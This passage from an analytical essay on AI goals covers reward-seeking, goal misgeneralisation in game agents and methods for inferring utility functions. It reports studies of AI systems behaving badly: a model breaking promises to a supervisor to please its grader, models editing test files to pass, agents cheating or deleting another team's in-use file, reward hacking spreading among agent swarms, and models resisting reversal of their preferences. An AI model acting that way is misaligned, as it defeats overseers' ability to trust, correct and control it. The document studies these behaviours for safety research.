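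Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that high rewards anywhere eventually influence the agent's choices everywhere, which would require more thorough exploration than real agents do. Turner writes that if the theorems applied to people, a learning algorithm could force someone to cross the world for a very rewarding drug that they had never tried.

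If the second claim is right, a designer who minimises the distance between the reward function and the true utility function is minimising the wrong quantity. A reward function that differs from the designer's preferences might give the agent better goals than one that matches them. This is possible in principle, but errors in reward functions often show up in behaviour. The boat in *CoastRunners*, for example, circled because doing so scored well under its faulty reward function, whether or not its policy valued points.

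The prediction is narrower than the essay's title suggests. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Turner also accepts that agents may come to value reward as a weaker, secondary goal, and says that the essay does not analyse language models. The robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, so it does not seize the button. That reasoning may not apply to a language model, which has read a great deal about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning starts.

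### Goal misgeneralisation

The first experiments on the question used much simpler agents that played video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. They contrast this with a failure of capability, where an agent in a new environment does nothing sensible. They write that Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Vladimir Mikulik (2019), a member of that group, were perhaps the first to make this distinction explicit.

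To define goal misgeneralisation formally, one needs a test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ (tau), which is a record of what the policy did. On one explanation, the policy is an agent that pursues some reward function R. On the other, it is a device, d, which follows a fixed rule without optimising anything. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so they average over all of them:

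p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The η (eta) terms are prior probabilities, or how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone has seen the behaviour. The first sum is the agent mixture and the second is the device mixture. Under Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ) for the trajectories it produces.

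In an example with invented numbers, a robot on a grid can move in four directions, and its goal might be any of ten squares, each five moves away. An agent takes one particular shortest path to its goal 90% of the time, and otherwise takes one of the other 1,023 five-move paths at random. A device picks every move at random. If the robot takes the agent's usual path to one of the ten squares, the agent mixture, which weights the ten goals equally, gives this path a probability of about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the device mixture gives it (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.001. The robot therefore counts as an agent, and if its designer wanted it to go to a different square, its goal has misgeneralised. If the robot instead takes a five-move path that leads to none of the ten squares, the agent mixture gives that path a probability of only about 0.0001, which is below the device mixture's 0.001, so the robot counts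 as a device.

By the same calculation, the probability of each reward function R after seeing the behaviour τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), so R is a plausible behavioural objective if it was plausible beforehand and makes the observed behaviour likely.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid where the possible goals were all the squares the agent could reach. In the table, a lower negative logarithm means a higher probability.

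| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has memorised a route and gets stuck from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classified all four correctly. But the test was easy, because Langosco and colleagues built the trajectories themselves and the list of possible goals contained the right one. They concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments. In their other experiments, they judged the agents' goals from behaviour without calculating either mixture.

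### Coins, cheese and keys

Those experiments used modified versions of games from Procgen, a set of environments that generates new levels automatically, so agents cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

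They then trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it more. Agents that had never seen a misplaced coin still missed it slightly less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so they had not entirely ignored it.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze game, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, so it was not always in the corner itself. These agents still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large.

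In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The reward function favours neither choice, because it gave points for an object that was both yellow and a line. Whether this agent is misaligned therefore depends on whether the designer cared about the shape or the colour.

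In the last game, the agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest, and only opened chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The agent treated keys as an end rather than a means, as in the examples of Marklund and colleagues, but here the reward function was correct.

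These agents had two trained parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic assigns a number to each situation, as a utility function does, but only the actor determines what the agent does after training. In 950 images from CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been during training, but the actor went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor's apparent goal was to move right, while the critic's was to be at the wall and the reward was for the coin, so the critic's estimates would give the wrong utility function for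 the agent.

The evidence is limited because the networks were small by current standards and the researchers designed the games so that two goals would lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour in the test. Langosco and colleagues also point out that goal misgeneralisation does not require a mesa-optimiser, and that they did not show that their agents were mesa-optimisers. Still, the results show that a correct reward function and skilled behaviour do not guarantee that an agent has the right goal.

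A similar ambiguity occurs in language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. The alignment data was therefore compatible with more than one set of values, and the earlier training helped determine which set a model acquired.

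### Language models that follow the grader

In the games, agents learned goals that had merely accompanied the reward. A sufficiently informed model could also learn to pursue the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested language models for this. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

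A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to please the user behave identically whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made models believe that they disagree. They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and memos. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. In a shorter companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they give the measure as

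grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

A gap of 100 percentage points means the model always follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it favors the user's. The documents must give the user the opposite preference, because if they described only the grader's preference, the model might treat it as the user's too.

In Everitt and Hutter's terms, the researchers change the agent's beliefs ξ, leave its utility function U alone, and observe what happens to its choices. Putting the office robot in a room with a reachable camera serves the same purpose, but with this method the researchers change what the model believes about its situation instead of the situation itself.

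They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others.

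One task tests the model's honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but to get access it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use it. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having opposite preferences about honesty and finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
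|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as in the first condition. So its behaviour changed mainly because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A designer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model values keeping promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

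To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they learned to pass by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention test files, so the training seems to have taught the models more than how to edit them.

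The rise should be interpreted cautiously because it comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks. The extra documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader, and a capable model might recognise that someone had planted those beliefs. The method also cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or for another reason, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, which makes it hard to express as a single utility function for the whole model.

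These results weaken Turner's prediction but don't refute it. When asked for an odd number and shown a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, one checkpoint answered 4, choosing reward over the task. But Turner's definition requires an agent to choose this way reliably, and the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only 39–42% of cases in the tests designed to detect reward-seeking. The models that Denison and colleagues trained rewrote their own reward functions less than 1% of the time, which fits Turner's view better.

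Højmark and colleagues, however, cite evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The representation therefore influenced what the model did, whether or not pleasing the grader was its final goal.

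In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit its grader, in the kind of training used for commercial models. Højmark and colleagues summarise it as showing that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can make them misaligned on prompts unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the behaviour is allowed partly remedies this, as it reduces the conflict between what the designer seems to want and what earns reward. The same rewarded actions can therefore lead to different goals, depending on how the model interprets them.

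### What a cheating rate shows about a goal

Companies choosing between models usually see simpler figures. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

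Since the models faced the same scenarios, this is strong evidence that their policies differ. It is much weaker evidence about their utility functions, partly because cheating, according to Faisal, includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. An agent whose goal was a high score might do this, but so might one whose only goal was free space, or one that had not recognized that the file was in use.

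Three models could each cheat in half of their runs for different reasons. The first wants a high score. The second wants to finish its tasks and doesn't care about rules. The third has neither aim but learned a habit in training, such as skipping difficult tests. They would react differently if the situation changed. If the first model learned that nobody would score its work, it would have no reason to cheat, while the second would carry on. The third might skip a test even when it could easily have passed it. Højmark and colleagues note in the companion article that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other.

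A low cheating rate is also ambiguous. A model whose only goal is a high score will not cheat if it expects the grader to notice, so its rate could be near zero even if its utility function is far from its designer's. Similarly, the o3 checkpoint kept its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The rate also depends on how evaluators detect cheating. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants exploits in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent uses them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and describes its rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for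 GPT-5.4. AISI counted actions as cheating if they broke the rules or went outside the task's scope, and said that cheating did not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

A model's rate of reward hacking varies with its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

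A fixed utility function could explain part of this. An agent that wants its work accepted learns from an accepted cheat that cheating can get work accepted. But Vaid also found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, although copying it was unlikely to get their work accepted. Imitation also seems to influence the agents, and a utility function that scores only acceptance would omit it.

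A cheating rate also ignores how much damage each cheat does. A model that cheats in 1% of runs and does 100 units of damage each time does the same average damage per run as one that cheats in half of its runs and does 2 units each time. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor cheating is a warning about more serious situations. That is reasonable if the same goal causes cheating in both settings, but if the minor cheating is a habit from coding exercises, it may not carry over.

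## Inferring an agent's utility function from its behaviour

Several different goals can produce the same cheating rate, so a more detailed record of behaviour would be better evidence of what an agent wants. But even a perfect record of what the agent would do in every possible situation would not determine its utility function. To infer one, an observer also has to make assumptions about how the agent turns goals and beliefs into actions.

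### Every policy maximises something

For any policy that never acts at random, we can construct a utility function that the policy maximises. The function gives 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy would take, and 0 to all other histories.

A utility function over whole histories can fit even circular preferences. If a system chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, the function can assign 1 to taking B when the options were A and B, 1 to taking C when they were B and C, and so on. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem rules out circular preferences only because it fixes the list of outcomes in advance. Everitt and Hutter let utility functions depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions, so their definition allows functions constructed to fit the behaviour in this way.

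We learn nothing about an agent from the claim that it has a utility function until we restrict which functions count. A function constructed to fit the agent's policy only restates that policy, so nobody could use it to predict an action they didn't already know. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) mention two ways to exclude such functions. One is to penalise complicated utility functions. The other, which they adopt, is to consider only functions of things outside the agent, such as the state of the room.

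### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), expresses how much a given utility function helps:

1. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does.
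2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
3. Compare its predictions with those of someone who considers all actions equally likely.

For a single choice among n actions, the policies in step 1 make the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The number β (beta) is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The measure is then

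MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

where π_β is the policy with rationality β, the logarithms are natural, and the average is over what the agent does. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function being tested is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has β = log 2, which also gives an 80% probability of going to the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

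Doubling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, because the best β halves and the predicted policy stays the same. This avoids the problem of units that affects Everitt and Hutter's measure. It also improves on the common practice of fixing β at 1. With β fixed, a mouse that always finds the cheese has an average log probability of −0.13 under the original function and −0.018 under the doubled one, so it would seem more goal-directed merely because the utility function was doubled.

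However, β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, but note that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random choice. Anyone studying misalignment needs that sign, as the office robot shows. Its true utilities are 0 for doing nothing, 1 for cleaning and −1 for covering the camera, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. If the utility functions may depend on which of the three results occurs, the signed scores are as follows.

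| Robot that always | MEG for the true utility | MEG for the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | −1.10 |
| Cleans | 1.10 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | −1.10 | 1.10 |

The maximum is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The zeros arise because no value of β gives the middle of three evenly spaced options a probability above one in three. Without the signs, the robot that covers its camera would appear fully directed at both its designer's goal and the proxy.

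When nobody knows which utility function to test, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) takes the highest score that any function in a class achieves. That function may not be the one that produced the behaviour. In an experiment on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the optimal policy each time. The policy's score for the true reward function fell as the goal grew, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But the search over all functions still gave a high score, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better. An observer who took that function as the agent's goal would wrongly conclude that the agent was misaligned.

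It is also hard to tell means from ends using MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent that can influence a target only through an intermediate variable scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. Suppose the office robot can affect its owner's mood only through the state of the room. Even if it cleans solely to please the owner, it will score at least as high for the state of the room as for the owner's mood. This helps detect that an agent has some long-term goal, because evidence of the goal must show up in the near future. But the scores do not show whether the robot would keep pursuing a clean room or the owner's good mood if cleaning stopped pleasing the owner.

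The MEG score also depends on which variables the utility function may use. If these include the agent's own actions, every non-random policy gets the maximum score, so measuring how directed a language model is at the text it writes would be uninformative. If the observers leave out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MEG covers only situations in which someone has observed the agent, and a goal that predicts behaviour there may not predict it elsewhere, as happened with the CoinRun agents once the coin moved.

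MacDermott and colleagues compare their measure, MEG, with a test that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. The 2018 test calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device", much like the test that Langosco and colleagues used. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action and occasionally acts at random. To exclude goals tailored to fit the behaviour, they give higher prior probability to utility functions that a short program can compute. The resulting probability depends on this prior. MEG instead gives an amount of evidence, which depends on the choice of variables.

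### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the observed agent is rational apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what can be inferred without that assumption. They focus on an AI that must learn a human's preferences, but their formal results apply to any agent's policy.

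They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a pair that produces it:

p(R) = π

The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

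The usual remedy in such cases is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails here, using three pairs that they call degenerate because they merely restate the policy:

- An indifferent planner, which always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
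- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Here, the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Given any pair that fits the agent's policy, a short instruction produces the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more short instructions turn the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits, so a preference for simplicity cannot exclude them.

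An agent's behaviour also can't establish whether the agent likes or dislikes something. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so does a planner that does the opposite of what p would do, combined with −R. The two reversals cancel, and describing them takes only a few extra symbols.

The table applies this to an office robot that always covers its camera. The last column gives the robot's misalignment under Everitt and Hutter's measure if we take that row's reward function as its utility function and give the three actions equal odds.

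| Planner | Reward for doing nothing, cleaning and covering | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0, 1, 2 (the proxy) | 2.45 |
| Greedy (degenerate pair) | 0, 0, 1 | 2.64 |
| Anti-greedy (degenerate pair) | 0, 0, −1 | 0.19 |
| Anti-greedy | 0, 1, −1 (the true utility) | 0 |
| Indifferent (degenerate pair) | 0, 0, 0 | undefined |

In the fourth row, the robot has exactly its designer's goals but is as bad as possible at pursuing them. All five rows predict the same behaviour, yet the misalignment ranges from none to more than the proxy would give. Someone who knows only the robot's policy therefore cannot calculate its misalignment.

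Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that Occam's razor would favour wrong answers. They point out that a realistic account of human planning has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so any particular account contains information that the behaviour does not.

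These arguments are weaker for machines. The correct pair for a chess program made of a search routine and a short scoring function may be as simple as any other. But simplicity would still not identify it, because the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair would be about equally simple. The theorems also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character description, although it is hard to see how without already knowing which pair is correct.

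A wrong choice can lead to high regret. Behaviour from an unknown planner is no more informative than a reward signal with unlimited corruption, so Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound for corrupt rewards, under which any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

### Beliefs and utilities

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour is consistent with more than one utility function if the observer doesn't know what the agent believes. If we divide the probability of a state of the world by some positive number and multiply all utilities in that state by the same number, expected utility does not change. The new probabilities may no longer add up to 1, but rescaling them all equally fixes that without affecting any choice.

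Suppose a robot decides to mop a dark room. It might consider dirt 50% likely and value mopping at 2 if there is dirt and −1 if there isn't, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Or it might consider dirt only 20% likely but value mopping at 8 if there is dirt and −1 if there isn't, for an expected utility of 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If, in the second case, the robot also values every other outcome in a dirty room four times as highly as in the first, and values outcomes in a clean room the same, all its expected utilities are 1.6 times as large, so it always makes the same choices in both cases.

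Showing the robots new evidence would not help an observer tell them apart, because evidence that doubles the odds of dirt does so for both, and their choices still match. The observer needs some other way to learn their beliefs, or a reason to assume that the value of a clean floor does not depend on whether it was dirty before.

The robot that covers its camera may have either the wrong goal or a false belief, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. Højmark and colleagues avoided part of this problem by instilling beliefs in their models and comparing how the models behaved.

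### What the standard models recover

In practice, inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner in advance. Skalse and Abate analyse the three most common models of behaviour:

- An optimal agent always takes a best action, and chooses equally among ties.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the return it can expect if it takes that action and then behaves optimally.
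- A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

If the agent fits the Boltzmann or entropy model, its policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution, so the observer learns how the agent ranks all policies, whereas optimal behaviour reveals only which policies are best.

Mistakes are informative because bad mistakes are rarer than mild ones. An office robot with the designer's utilities and β = 1 cleans 67% of the time, does nothing 24% of the time and covers its camera 9% of the time. An observer can infer from the ratios between these frequencies that the utility gap between cleaning and doing nothing is the same as the gap between doing nothing and covering the camera. If the robot always cleaned, its behaviour would fit those utilities, but it would also fit a function that assigns 0.5 to covering the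 camera.

All this assumes that the model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate prove that very small errors can make the inference badly wrong. For example, a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 whose utilities for doing nothing, cleaning and covering are 0, 0.01 and −0.01 cleans 33.7% of the time. With the opposite utilities of 0, −0.01 and 0.01, it cleans 33.0% of the time. A slight error in measuring its behaviour could therefore make an observer infer the exact opposite of its preferences.

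Skalse and Abate prove that excluding reward functions close to zero by setting a minimum size does not help. A reward function can be large because of potential shaping alone, which does not affect behaviour, while the part that does affect behaviour is tiny. Their theorem covers every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward function, including the Boltzmann and entropy models.

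A wrong discount rate can be just as damaging. In this example, based on one of theirs, an agent can go directly to its destination or stop halfway.

| | Direct route | Start to halfway stop | Halfway stop to destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Function B | 1 | 900 | −1,000 |

With a discount rate of 0.9, the detour is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 under function B, the same as under function A, so the agent takes the direct route under either function. An observer who believes the discount rate is 0.89 will calculate that the detour is worth 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10 under function B. When the agent takes the direct route, this observer will rule out function B, even if it is the correct one.

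Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in the discount rate, however small, the inferred function can be about 0.5 or more away from the true one, on a scale where 1 means opposite preferences. The same holds if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities the agent plans with. Suppose the reward function gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. On the slippery grid described earlier, trying to go right is then worthwhile. If the agent believes that the grid is slippery but the observer assumes that the agent doesn't believe this, the observer will conclude that the agent likes moving straight right, the one rightward move its reward function penalises. By contrast, an error in β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred function.

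These are worst cases, and a reward function with a bonus of 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000 is an odd one for an agent to have. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting inference to plausible reward functions may avoid some of the problems, provided that these include the true one. Their longer paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee that inference will work, but they do not show that it usually fails.

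### Ways to reduce the ambiguity

Observing an agent in several environments can narrow down its reward function if its planner is known, as Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 for maximum-causal-entropy agents. For example, if an office robot always cleans, blocking its access to the cleaning supplies would show whether it prefers to do nothing or to cover the camera. But if the planner is unknown, observing the agent in more environments is not enough to identify the reward function. A planner that does the opposite of the true one, with the opposite reward function, predicts the same behaviour in all of them.

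Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People already share many of these assumptions, without which they could not agree so often about what others want. For the office robot, assuming that it isn't systematically self-defeating removes both anti-greedy rows from the table. That assumption is reasonable for a system trained by reinforcement learning, since training would tend to eliminate a policy that reliably got the lowest reward. The observer still has to choose between the proxy and a function that rewards only covering the camera.

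Observers can also learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt met significant practical difficulties.

Engineers can inspect every part of an AI system's mechanism, which they cannot do with a person. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the algorithm a network has learned might reveal which variables it pursues, and that the answer might still hold in new situations. In 2024 they considered such methods to be in their infancy. Inspection would also have to show how the network uses what it represents. A network with an internal number that tracks dirt could minimise that number, maximise it or ignore it. In CoinRun, for example, the actor did not follow the values that the critic assigned to situations.

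### Utilities of language models

Language models allow a more direct approach, because researchers can ask them to choose. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt presented two events and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the events in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

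They then fitted a model in which the utility of each event varies randomly around an average µ with standard deviation σ. The probability that x beats y is

P(x beats y) = Φ((µ_x − µ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, x wins about 92% of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking with some noise.

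The preferences of larger models came closer to those of an agent with a utility function. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of events, compared with 25% if the choices were made by coin flips. The utility that larger models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity predicted its fitted utilities, and did so better in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

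Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and that some of the values are alarming. They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to assign lower utility to a future in which their strongest preferences were reversed, much like the agents in Everitt and Hutter's analysis that protect their goals.

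The exchange rates are less reliable than the rankings. To calculate them, the researchers fitted a curve U = a × ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, ten lives in the first have the same utility as one life in the second when the second country's b is higher by 2.3 × a. If utility barely changes with the number of lives, a is small, so even a slight preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate.

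### Forced choices and coherence

The prompts did not let the models say that they had no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the main conclusions about how models value lives did not replicate when a model could express indifference. They also found that trivial changes to a questionnaire, such as reversing the order of the answers, often moved models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked about their preferences, they gave one of these answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

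A forced choice makes every model seem to meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern completeness condition. But neutral answers do not prove that a model has no preference, because developers often train models to avoid taking sides, and such a model might still favour one option when it has to act.

Another criticism is that a ranking of fixed options may not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took events from the same dataset and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare each version with 30 unrelated events, 20 times each. If a model is coherent, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same event. This held for only 59.5% of the seven-version series on average, and for 80.1% with the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when the models compared two versions of the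 same event, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

Coherence scores did not increase steadily with model size. With reasoning turned off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict. A series fails if the win rate drops just once from 50% to 48%. On average, though, a steadily rising curve fitted the results well. A series also passes if the win rate never changes, which may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rates were notably flat. The results suggest that the models have approximate rankings with many local reversals, which is a weaker finding than either a well-defined utility function or no preferences at all.

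*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a way to separate noise from real incoherence. The test is whether a single order of seven moral principles fits the model's choices. For every pair, the model must choose the higher-ranked principle at least half the time, or at least 90% of the time in a stricter version. A model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, fails both versions. A model that follows a fixed order 60% of the time for every pair is just as noisy but passes the lenient version.

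### From stated preferences to actions

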